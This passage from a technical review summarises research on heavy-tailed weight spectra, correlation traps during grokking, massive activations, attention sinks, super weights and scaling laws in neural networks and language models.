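Repeated multiplication by random factors can also create power laws, a mechanism Kesten analysed in 1973. Suppose that at every step a number either doubles, with probability 1/3, or halves, with probability 2/3, and then increases by 1. In the long run, its distribution has a power-law tail with α of about 2. Gradient descent on random batches can behave similarly, since each step may stretch or shrink the distance between the weights and a minimum of the loss. However, existing analyses of this mechanism predict heavy tails in the weights themselves,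 and the mechanism seems to operate mainly when training is chaotic.

The tail seems to depend on more than the data. Correlations in large datasets often have power-law spectra, which a network might absorb, and Hodgkinson and colleagues agree that the data matter. But measurements show that different architectures trained on the same dataset don't have similar exponents, as they should if only the data mattered.

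Hodgkinson and colleagues base their own explanation on eigenvalue repulsion, the tendency of a random matrix's eigenvalues not to lie very close together. The Marchenko-Pastur law describes the compact spectrum that results. They argue that training imposes structure on a network's features, which restricts the possible eigenvectors and weakens the repulsion. They describe this with a generalized Marchenko-Pastur law that has an extra parameter, κ. Lower values of κ mean weaker repulsion and a heavier tail, whatever the distribution of the individual matrix entries. In this model, correlations in the data and less randomness in training also make the tail heavier.

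The model replaces gradient descent with an idealized process that balances lowering the loss against staying close to the initial distribution. It therefore shows that structure can produce these spectra without heavy-tailed weights, but not how much each cause contributes in a real network.

This type of spectrum doesn't require a useful pattern in the data. Wilson and colleagues trained an image classifier after randomly reassigning all its training labels, so it could only memorize them. The generalized law still fitted the layer they examined very well.

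### How well the spectrum predicts performance

Wilson and colleagues, who include Mahoney, also compared several spectral measures on published image classifiers. The exponent α alone was a poor predictor of accuracy. Some related measures, including the size of the weights and the product of α and the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue, had predicted accuracy well in 2021 and still did on the original versions of those networks. On the versions available in May 2026, which developers had tuned more heavily, these measures no longer predicted accuracy across model families, or even within the ResNet family.

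To explain why spectra predict quality at all, Wilson and colleagues turned to Bayesian statistics. They treat the last layer's weights as unknown and ask how probable the training targets are, given the features that the rest of the network has learned. The negative logarithm of this probability is called the free energy, and lower values are better. If the last layer fits the targets exactly with the smallest possible weights, its spectrum is enough to compare networks trained on the same data. With the best choice of one remaining setting, the free energy per output is a constant plus

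½ ln(A/G),

where A is the ordinary mean of the eigenvalues and G is their geometric mean.

This expression is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a long tail raises it. For example, eigenvalues of 1 and 1 give 0, while 1.9 and 0.1 give about 0.42. Within the family of spectra that Wilson and colleagues consider, the free energy is lowest in the limit of the Marchenko-Pastur law, which describes random weights, but random weights generally can't fit complicated training data. Among networks that do fit their data, the measure favours those whose spectra are closest to random. On this account, a heavy tail is more like a drawback that comes with fitting the data than an advantage in itself.

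The free energy predicted accuracy moderately well. Its rank correlation with accuracy, which would be −1 if lower free energy always meant higher accuracy, was −0.71 for a large collection of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models. With only six models in each family, unrelated rankings would produce correlations at least this strong, in either direction, about 18% of the time for Pythia and 10% for Qwen3.5. Size alone might also rank the models in each family well, since larger models usually perform better.

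The measure failed for vision transformers and for networks that randomly switch off some features before the last layer during training, and the image result leaves out both. Wilson and colleagues also followed individual image classifiers as they trained and found that the free energy closely tracked the test error, but they had to choose the remaining setting using the moment when test error was lowest. Choosing it from the weights alone gave very poor results for these classifiers, although it worked for the language models.

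Martin's experiments on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits also give little reason to treat 2 as a target. With the AdamW optimizer, the first layer's α soon fell below 2 and stayed there while accuracy rose. With Muon, the first two layers settled near 4, but accuracy after 20 passes through the data was about the same. Martin used different fitting options for the first layer in the two cases, so its exponents aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. He then added a step to AdamW that pushes each layer's α towards 2. Over five runs, this brought the exponents closer to 2, but test accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. In a preliminary experiment, however, the same step restored the accuracy of a badly overfitted network.

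### Doubts about the power law

Part of the difficulty may lie in the power-law fit. Hodgkinson and colleagues point out that other distributions can have tails that look just like power laws in practice. One is the log-normal, which describes a quantity whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Another is a power law multiplied by a slow exponential decay, which can fit weight spectra better than a pure power law. Their model predicts this shape for trained weight matrices. With this decay, every average is finite, so α = 2 is no longer an exact boundary, though it may still matter for eigenvalues well below the point where the decay dominates.

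A good estimate of α doesn't guarantee that the spectrum has the properties of a power law either. Martin examined 30 small networks trained to classify digits at six learning rates. At the highest rate, the first layer's α averaged 2.004 over five runs, very close to the proposed optimum of 2. He divided the tail into four bands of equal width on a logarithmic scale. In a power law with α = 2, each band should contribute equally to the sum of eigenvalues. The bands contributed 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times their average. Martin suggests that the limited number of eigenvalues or a departure from an ideal power law might explain the excess in the top band.

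Wilson and colleagues cite Hu and colleagues (2025), who argue that the heaviness of the tail also depends on the ratio of a matrix's rows to its columns. Two layers with different shapes may therefore have different exponents even if they have learned equally well.

### Correlation traps

Shuffling a layer's weights normally removes the heavy tail from its spectrum. Prakash and Martin (2026) looked for exceptions in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*. They fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix and counted those clearly beyond the law's edge, which they call correlation traps.

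They tested this on networks that show grokking, a delay between memorizing the training data and performing well on new data. One was a three-layer digit classifier trained on only 1,000 images for 10 million steps. It fitted the training images early. Its test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell, although training accuracy remained perfect. There were no traps before or around the peak. By the end, the first layer had 7.5 traps on average and the second had one. With weight decay, the first layer had only two traps, and test accuracy fell much less.

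A small transformer trained on modular addition (in which numbers wrap around, as on a clock) followed the same course. Its average test accuracy was 40% in the memorizing phase, 97% after grokking and 68% in the final phase. Its weight matrices averaged 0 traps in the first two phases and 4.9 in the final phase. A GPT-2-type model trained on artificial facts also developed traps as its test accuracy declined. Traps therefore distinguish a network that has not yet learned to generalize from one that has lost the ability, which the accuracies alone do not.

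Despite their name, traps must come from the values of the weights, because shuffling destroys any correlations between the weights' positions. Prakash and Martin found extreme individual weights in all three layers of the digit classifier late in training. A single weight can create an outlier if its square is well above the edge of the shuffled spectrum, though the traps they saw more often came from several large weights together. So the usual rule that a heavy-tailed spectrum comes with ordinary weights can fail in overtrained networks.

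In the digit classifier, traps were an earlier warning sign than α. Martin reports that the average α dropped below 2 only after the first traps had formed and test accuracy had begun to fall. He attributes the delay to the traps, which distort the spectrum and therefore the fit.

It is less clear that traps cause the decline. The overtrained digit classifier labelled almost all images of pure noise as a 5, and replacing one trap with random values greatly weakened its bias towards 5 on real digits. But replacing a trap usually lowered test accuracy further or made little difference. Prakash and Martin classify a trap as harmful if replacing it changes accuracy in either direction, so a "harmful" trap may contain something the network needs. They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but acknowledge that this doesn't show the models have overfitted.

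### Removing outliers and bulk

Researchers can test which parts of a spectrum matter by deleting them. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) did this to the attention layers of four language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Besides the matrices that produce queries and keys, each attention layer has a value matrix, which extracts from a token the information to pass on, and an output matrix, which writes that information into the residual stream. Dewage and colleagues divided the singular values, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, into outliers above an estimated Marchenko-Pastur edge and a bulk containing the rest. They then set some of the singular values to zero and tested the models without retraining.

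MMLU is a test of academic and professional knowledge with four options per question, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, has the same baseline.

| Model | Removed | MMLU before and after | HellaSwag before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | All outliers | 62.7% → 26.9% | 81.4% → 25.6% |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 41% of the bulk | 35.2% → 29.2% | 76.1% → 75.4% |
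| LLaMA-2-7B | 41% of the bulk | 45.8% → 35.8% | 76.0% → 73.7% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55% of the bulk | 45.8% → 32.9% | 76.0% → 71.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 27% of the bulk, value matrices only | 66.0% → 25.4% | 82.1% → 64.9% |

Without its outliers, Mistral-7B did little better than guessing. Removing part of the bulk hardly affected the first two LLaMA models' HellaSwag scores but lowered their MMLU scores by 6 to 13 points. These losses are substantial because the models originally scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When Dewage and colleagues removed 55% of LLaMA-2's bulk, the model lost 62% of its advantage over guessing. Removing 7,013 small singular values from LLaMA-3's value matrices wiped out its MMLU performance.

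The bulk therefore contains learned information, not just noise left over from initialization. This fits the earlier theoretical result that a layer can contain many learned directions without a visible break in its spectrum. Recalling facts seems to depend on the bulk more than choosing a sensible continuation does.

However, the line between outliers and bulk is doubtful. About a third of the singular values in Mistral's attention matrices count as outliers, far more than a few spikes above a random background. With the usual formula for the edge, Dewage and colleagues' noise estimate puts the threshold for a square matrix at twice the median squared singular value. In a purely random square matrix, about 31% of the squared singular values would exceed that threshold. The experiments thus mainly compare the largest third of the spectrum with random selections from the rest, and they do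 so in different models. They still show that large singular values matter a great deal and that small ones can matter too, but they do not show where learned structure begins.

Martin's theory predicts that a layer at α = 2 keeps its contribution to test accuracy if one deletes everything outside a selected group of large eigenvalues. Dewage and colleagues didn't test this prediction directly, because they selected singular values by a different rule. But the damage from removing small singular values makes it doubtful that the prediction holds for factual knowledge in language models.

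### A recurring shape

Heavy-tailed spectra rule out any theory that treats a trained layer's weights as independent draws from an ordinary distribution. Such a theory describes the layer after its weights are randomly shuffled, which can make its largest eigenvalues many times smaller. Adding a few spikes (isolated large eigenvalues) to a random matrix doesn't fix the theory if the tail is continuous and the bulk of the spectrum also contains learned information.

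Yet the tails are also a regularity visible only in the whole matrix. Wilson and colleagues used the same four-parameter formula to fit the last layers of an image classifier and of Pythia-12B, although the networks differ in architecture, data and task. The matrix's dimensions fix one parameter, so three fitted numbers summarize the distribution of hundreds or thousands of eigenvalues. Using the formula does not require knowing what any individual weight does.

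A macroscopic law would also have to relate these numbers to something else, such as what the network can do, and so far the evidence for such a relation is much weaker than the evidence for the shape of the tail. The exponent differs between architectures trained on the same data, and networks with very different exponents can be about equally accurate. Free energy is inconsistent even within a single model. In Pythia-12B, lower free energy in the last layer went with better performance during training, but in most of the query and key matrices it went with worse performance.

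## Massive activations and attention sinks in language models

The values that pass through a language model can be even more unequal than the eigenvalues of its weight matrices. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, a typical entry in its residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2, but the largest reaches about 2,600. An activation is any value that a network computes from its input, and researchers call these extreme ones massive activations. They usually occur at the first token of a text. That token also tends to be an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of its meaning.

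### Outlier features, sinks and super weights

Researchers ran into the milder kind of outlier while trying to shrink models through quantization, which saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. One common method scales a group of values so that the largest becomes 127, then rounds them to whole numbers. A value of 0.2 becomes 25 if the largest value is 1, but 0 if the largest is 60, so a single outlier can cause the rest of the group to round to 0.

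Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found that such methods failed in larger models because a few channels, which they called outlier features, contained values up to 20 times as large as those in other channels. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, each text produced about 150,000 outliers, all in the same six channels. Setting those channels to zero raised the model's perplexity by 600–1,000%, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels raised it by about 0.1%. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens.

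In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) discovered attention sinks while trying to make models process endless text. One way to limit memory is to keep only the most recent tokens. When Llama-2-13B could attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, its perplexity was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 reduced it to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their content.

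Massive activations are rarer and more extreme than outlier features. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, defined them loosely as values above 100 that are at least about 1,000 times the median. When LLaMA2-7B processes a short text, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in its residual stream after one layer qualify. They occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. An outlier feature, by contrast, is large at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 35 outlier features in two LLaMA2 models, none in a channel with massive activations.

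Setting LLaMA2-7B's four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear lowered the model's average accuracy on five tests from 69% to 37% and made its perplexity too large to compute. But replacing the four values with their averages over 100 texts had almost no effect. The model therefore depends heavily on these values, although they carry hardly any information about the text.

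Sometimes this dependence is on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, deleted one weight from Llama-7B, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Deleting 7,000 other very large weights, some larger than this one, raised perplexity only to 6.08. Given the words "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81% probability. Without that one weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9%.

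The super weight connects a neuron in an early feedforward layer to the channel with the massive activation, and deleting the weight reduced that activation by 75%. Restoring the activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways. Yu and colleagues found one to six super weights in each model they list.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models by deleting weights at the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. In OLMo-7B, for example, perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. In five other models, they deleted weights chosen by size alone, which had no measurable effect. Those models may still have super weights, since a super weight need not be the largest, but it isn't safe to assume that every model has one. *Unveiling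 Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration in models whose feedforward layers consist of many separate networks, called experts, very few of which play a pivotal role.

### How a massive activation forms

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models. A feedforward neuron in these models computes two weighted sums of its normalized input h, written g·h and u·h. Its output is

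SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)).

SiLU(z) is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to 0 when z is large and negative. In one early feedforward layer of Llama 2 7B, SiLU hardly changes its input for tokens that develop massive activations, so each neuron's output is roughly (g·h)(u·h). Adding up the contributions of all neurons to a channel k with massive activations gives approximately

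q_k(s·h)²,

where q_k is a very large number and s is a fixed direction. If one token's component along s is ten times as large as another's, the layer's output for it is 100 times as large. The direction s is almost the same for all the channels with massive activations, which explains why they spike together and in nearly fixed proportions.

The first token's vector almost always lines up with s. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, and each early attention layer applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map turns its vector towards s. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in the vocabularies of seven models in the first position, and between 98.40% and 99.93% of them produced massive activations. The exceptions were mainly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed from their initial values. Full stops and line breaks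 attend mostly to themselves in early layers, so the model processes them much as it does a first token. But *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) reports that the computations leading to these large vectors differ between first and later tokens.

Once a massive activation is in the residual stream, it stays there because the middle layers add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few layers cancel it by adding values of about the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the massive activations appear in layer 2 and disappear in layer 31.

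*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also traces massive activations to one early layer in each model, and attributes part of the effect to that layer's normalization step, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor. In Qwen3-4B, the factors in this layer are largest for the channels where the first token is already strong, so those channels are amplified relative to the others before the token enters the feedforward part.

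The account of SiLU turned out to be too specific. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged in only one of the six models they examined. They found that a single channel of the normalized input, channel 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B, controls whether a massive activation forms. In one example, that channel's value was 8.8 for the first token and at most about 1 for the others, and no other channel of the first token exceeded 2.

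To test this, Mao and colleagues fed the layer random inputs containing a few large values. Moving the largest value to channel 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to channel 0 or 1742 did not. They also showed why the output still grows as the square of the input. When the value x in the critical channel is large, neurons with a positive weight g for that channel pass it on almost unchanged, and those with a negative weight shut off. The output therefore approaches x² times a fixed vector. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the layer's 8,192 neurons supplies nearly all of that vector, so an average over neurons could not describe the layer's effect on the first token.

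### From massive activation to attention sink

Normalization turns a massive activation into something an attention head can use. Suppose a token's vector has 4,096 entries, two of which are 2,600 and 1,500 while the rest are about 0.2. If we ignore the learned factors, normalization rescales the vector to a length of 64 (the square root of 4,096). The two large entries become about 55 and 32, and the others shrink to about 0.004. This removes almost everything that distinguished the token from others, so the next layer receives practically the same vector for every text.

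Each attention head computes the token's key from this vector, so the key is nearly constant too. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than any other key, so those tokens attend to it by default. Attention shares are proportional to e^score, so a modest lead in score is enough to draw much of the attention. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a first token that scores 7 points above 999 others with equal scores receives 52% of the attention.

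The order in which massive activations and attention sinks appear fits this explanation. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) compared the layers at which massive activations and attention to the first token increase most sharply. The increase in massive activations came two layers earlier in GPT-2, one layer earlier in Pythia, and at the same layer in Llama. But the comparison used only eight texts, and the order doesn't show whether sinks need massive activations.

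### Training models without them

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion weights, changing a few settings at a time to find out what each phenomenon depends on. They trained most of the models on 100 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if some token in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the head's attention on average.

| Change | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
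|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization of each layer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Head dimension of 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Adaptive gate on attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss counted only after the first 1,024 tokens | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |

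Extra normalization limits how much any layer can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh applies an S-shaped function to each value separately, so a huge value in one channel can't shrink the others. Both changes greatly reduced the largest activation without raising perplexity, yet sinks remained common. Massive activations are therefore only one way to produce a sink. With DynamicTanh, the first token still served as a default target, but the model marked it differently.

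Large activations can also occur with few sinks. When the loss counted only predictions after the first 1,024 tokens, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13%, while the largest activation grew tenfold.

Models whose feedforward layers were purely linear, or were replaced with attention layers, still developed sinks and activations of 600 to 700, so the type of feedforward layer matters less than one might expect from the mechanism. In these models, the large values built up over many layers instead of appearing in one.

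The head dimension is the number of entries in each query and key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that a small dimension leaves too little room to separate the sink's key from the others. Reducing the dimension from 128 to 8 makes sinks rare even when the attention layers keep their total size, so smaller layers don't seem to be the cause. A model with 512 heads of dimension 8, which has the same total size as 32 heads of dimension 128, had sinks in only 11.0% of its heads. Its perplexity was 10.7, so removing sinks this way makes the model's predictions worse.

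Gating removes them with almost no drawbacks. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied the output of attention by factors that depend on the current token and are often close to zero. Their models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, had no attention sinks. In the 7-billion-weight experiments, such an adaptive gate reduced both sinks and massive activations. Gates with fixed values left sinks in more than 40% of heads, so the gate needs to respond to the text.

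### Weight decay and the optimizer

Weight decay has a large effect on the size of massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) trained small models with 51 million weights and varied the decay coefficient β. The massive activation grew to a peak and then declined. The peak's height was roughly proportional to β^(−1/2), so reducing β to a quarter of its value made the peak about twice as high. Without weight decay, they saw no peak.

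They explain the peak as a balance between growth and decay. If m is the size of the activation, a simplified version of their model is

dm/dt = c/m − βm,

where c is a constant. The push to grow weakens as m increases and the pull of weight decay strengthens, so growth stops at m = √(c/β). McClendon and colleagues chose the form c/m to match the measured exponent, so the exponent doesn't independently confirm the model. However, the same term implies that m grows as the square root of time while decay is still negligible, and the weights that produce the activation did grow in this way.

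The size of a massive activation thus follows a fairly simple law, although it depends on very few parts of the network. The law covers only the activation's rise and peak. At the usual level of decay, the activation later shrank even though the weights that produce it kept growing, and McClendon and colleagues don't know why. The larger models fit this pattern reasonably well. Training a 7-billion-weight model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion halved its largest activation to 1,848 but raised the share of heads with a sink to 63.3%.

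Massive activations have a regular size, but the channels they appear in are determined by chance. In three runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds, the three largest channels at the sink token were 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. These channels were established by about step 4,000 of 143,000. Such variation between seeds would be expected because the channels are symmetric at initialization.

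Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which gives individual channels special significance and also sustains the largest channels. In Pythia-410M, the raw gradients pushed the weights behind the large channels to grow at a rate of only about 0.0001, below the weight decay coefficient of 0.01. After Adam's rescaling, the push toward growth was stronger than the decay.

Other optimizers might therefore produce fewer outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (2025) compared several and found that Muon consistently gave the lowest ratio of the largest value to the median. Higher learning rates raised this ratio with every optimizer. Park and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens using Muon, a simpler form of normalization and an extra transformation of the token vectors. The model did not develop extreme channels and withstood 4-bit quantization much better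 than a comparable model trained with Adam. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that the architecture changed too, so we can't tell how much of this improvement came from the optimizer.

### What attention sinks are for

Xiao and colleagues regard sinks as a side effect of softmax, which turns a head's scores into positive shares that add up to one. The head must therefore assign all of its attention even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token is a convenient target because every later token can attend to it.

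The requirement that the shares add up to one can't be the whole explanation. Xiao and colleagues trained a model with 160 million weights in which the shares could add up to less than one, and it still relied on the initial tokens. Its perplexity was 18.01 when it could attend to the first four tokens as well as recent ones, and 29,214 when it could attend only to recent ones. Conversely, gated models still use softmax but have few sinks or none.

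The gating results suggest that sinks let a head do nothing. If most of a head's attention goes to a token that contributes very little, or the same thing every time, the head leaves the other tokens' vectors almost unchanged. This would be useful for a specialized head, such as a retrieval head, which presumably has nothing to retrieve in most texts. An adaptive gate can turn down the head's output directly, so the head no longer needs a sink. A fixed gate doesn't remove that need, because it can't switch the head off for some tokens and on for others.

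Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that sinks have a more specific use, letting heads concentrate on nearby tokens and ignore distant ones. As evidence, they cite the drop in sinks when the training loss counted only tokens with a long context. But they measured sinks on texts of 64 tokens, far shorter than any context those models were trained to predict from, so the drop may partly reflect this mismatch.

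Barbero and colleagues (2025) argue that sinks prevent over-mixing, in which attention over many layers can make the vectors of different tokens too similar. Suppose each of 32 layers moves every token's vector 10% of the way towards their common average. Only about 3% of the original differences would remain. If a sink absorbed 90% of the attention and contributed nothing, each layer would move the vectors only 1% of the way, and about 72% of the differences would remain.

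On this account, sinks should matter most in long texts, where there are more tokens to mix. Experiments on 7-billion-weight models don't clearly support this, since increasing the maximum training context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens left the share of heads with a sink at about 46%. But the test texts were so short that these experiments are a weak test of the idea.

These explanations can all be partly right. One reason a head might need to do nothing is to limit the mixing of tokens, and softmax leaves an ordinary head few ways to do nothing other than attending to a sink.

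Massive activations may also serve to weaken the gradients that reach sinks during training. A sink receives gradients from the many later tokens that attend to it. Normalization divides these gradients by the size of the sink's vector, so a massive activation makes them smaller. When Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) reduced these gradients by other means in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, massive activations became much smaller while sinks remained. So sinks may be part of the reason massive activations grow during training, even though massive activations help produce sinks each time a trained model processes a text.

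Existing models may also rely on sinks more than is ideal. Shi and colleagues weakened the sinks in a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by masking some of the channels that enter attention. Without further training, the model's scores rose on all five tests they report, by less than one percentage point each.

### Misleading averages

A few extreme values can make an average meaningless. In the LLaMA2-7B example, four of about 40,000 values account for at least 96% of the sum of squares. The root-mean-square activation (the square root of the average square) is about 16, or 80 times the median. This root-mean-square value also depends on the length of the text, because the same four massive activations would contribute only a hundredth as much to the average square in a text 100 times as long.

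The ratio of the largest activation to the median can also mislead. In one layer of their 51-million-weight model, McClendon and colleagues saw this ratio rise throughout training, even though the largest activation peaked halfway through. After that, the largest activation fell, but the median fell faster.

Deleting parts at random is just as unreliable a way to find which parts matter, since thousands of random deletions from Llama-7B would almost certainly miss the super weight. A theory that assumes every weight has a small effect would be badly wrong about that weight.

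Massive activations are fairly easy to correct for because they are nearly constant. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A large-scale description can therefore treat them as a few fixed numbers and average over the other activations. The channels they occupy have to be measured separately for each model.

Massive activations also follow a regular overall pattern. In all seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues list, they appear in an early layer, occupy a few channels, and disappear near the end of the network. The pattern is less regular in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that sink tokens in these models rank lower by activation size, and less consistently, than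 in models with only ordinary attention. The token with the largest activation also changes more often from one layer to the next.

Massive activations and attention sinks are regular, but they aren't necessary features of trained networks. An extra normalization step removes most of the massive activations, and an adaptive gate removes most of both, with no increase in perplexity. Perplexity is an average over many predictions, so it might not rise even if a model lost a particular ability, but there is no sign that language modelling in general requires either phenomenon. But a model that has already learned to use massive activations does depend on them.

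## The simple laws that trained networks do follow

A language model's test loss is far more regular than averages taken inside the model, which massive activations and super weights can make misleading. For a given architecture and type of data, and with well-tuned training settings, the loss depends almost entirely on the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D. Engineers use this relation to forecast a model's loss before training it. The training compute is roughly 6ND arithmetic operations.

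### The scaling law for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens. With plenty of data, the loss was proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of weights, so doubling N lowered the loss by about 5%. With plenty of weights and limited data, the loss was proportional to D^(−0.095), where D is the number of tokens. The network's shape hardly affected the loss. A network with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600.

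A pure power law falls towards zero, which can't be right for text, because nobody can predict the next word perfectly. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited weights and data. The second term is the loss added by the network's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. The formula is often called the Chinchilla law, after a model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained according to their results.

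The two groups gave different advice on how to use more compute. For 100 times as much compute, Kaplan and colleagues' exponents imply a model about 29 times larger and only 3.5 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data about tenfold each.

Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected formula is

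L = 1.817 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366.

Suppose we know how a model with a billion weights performs and want to forecast the performance of models 10 and 100 times larger, all trained on 20 tokens per weight. Each model in the table takes 100 times as much compute to train as the one above it.

| Weights | Tokens | Model-size term | Data term | Loss (corrected fit) | Loss (original fit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
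| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 | 2.53 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 | 2.11 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 | 1.90 |

The two fits match for the smallest model but differ by 0.06 for the largest. At the scale of Chinchilla, the best use of compute is about 70 tokens per weight under the original constants and about 20 under the corrected ones, the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues actually used. Under the corrected formula, halving both reducible terms takes roughly seven times as many weights and tokens, or about 50 times the compute.

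### How well the forecasts work

OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) refitted the points in OpenAI's published chart. A pure power law gave a mediocre fit with an exponent of 0.067. Adding a floor made the fit almost perfect and raised the exponent to 0.120. Exponents from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies treat the floor the same way.

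The floor can be hard to measure. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to networks trained on particle physics data, and found that any irreducible loss between 0 and about 0.2 was consistent with the results, because all of its training runs were still far from the floor.

Marin's *About Delphi* describes a stricter test. The Marin team forecast the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights trained on 600 billion tokens, and registered the forecast in advance. Making the forecast took 300 times less compute than training the model, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

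Other tests suggest that the Chinchilla formula is only approximately right. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) concludes that it doesn't predict larger runs very well, and does worse as the gap in compute grows. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used 221 runs with up to 4 billion weights to predict 24 larger models. The average error was 1.34% for a power law and 0.79% for a formula that allows some curvature on a log-log plot.

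The law also depends on careful tuning. In the 404 runs that *Skaling* (2026) uses to compare formulas, the learning rate and batch size were near their best values for each combination of N and D. Without this, the measured losses would partly reflect bad settings. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found scaling estimates hard to reproduce and those from small models unreliable. With rigorous tuning, the paper itself finds scaling laws even in models with a few million weights, but it advises caution in extrapolating those laws.

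Self-averaging explains part of this regularity. Test loss varies little between seeds, so N and D can determine it. But self-averaging doesn't explain why the relation is close to a power law.

### Theories of the exponent

Simon and colleagues list several candidate explanations for the power law, most of which start from the data:

- **Data geometry:** If the data effectively vary along d dimensions, D examples leave gaps of a typical size proportional to D^(−1/d). Halving the gaps takes 2^d times as many examples, so the error falls as a power of D, with a smaller exponent for larger d.
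- **Task frequencies:** Suppose a network learns separate skills in order of how often they are useful, and the k-th skill matters in proportion to k^(−1.1). After it has learned n skills, the loss from those it still lacks is proportional to n^(−0.1).
- **Superposition:** A network that packs many concepts into m channels must let them overlap. The squared overlap between two random directions averages 1/m, so interference can fall as a power of the width even if the data contain no power law.

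Under the second explanation, the total loss could seem to fall smoothly even if the network learned each skill suddenly. With the numbers above, the thousandth skill removes only about 0.01% of the remaining reducible loss.

These explanations can all account for power laws, so finding one is weak evidence for any particular explanation. Predicting the exponent before measuring it is a much harder test. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet do this reliably across realistic settings, but they cite recent progress in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026).

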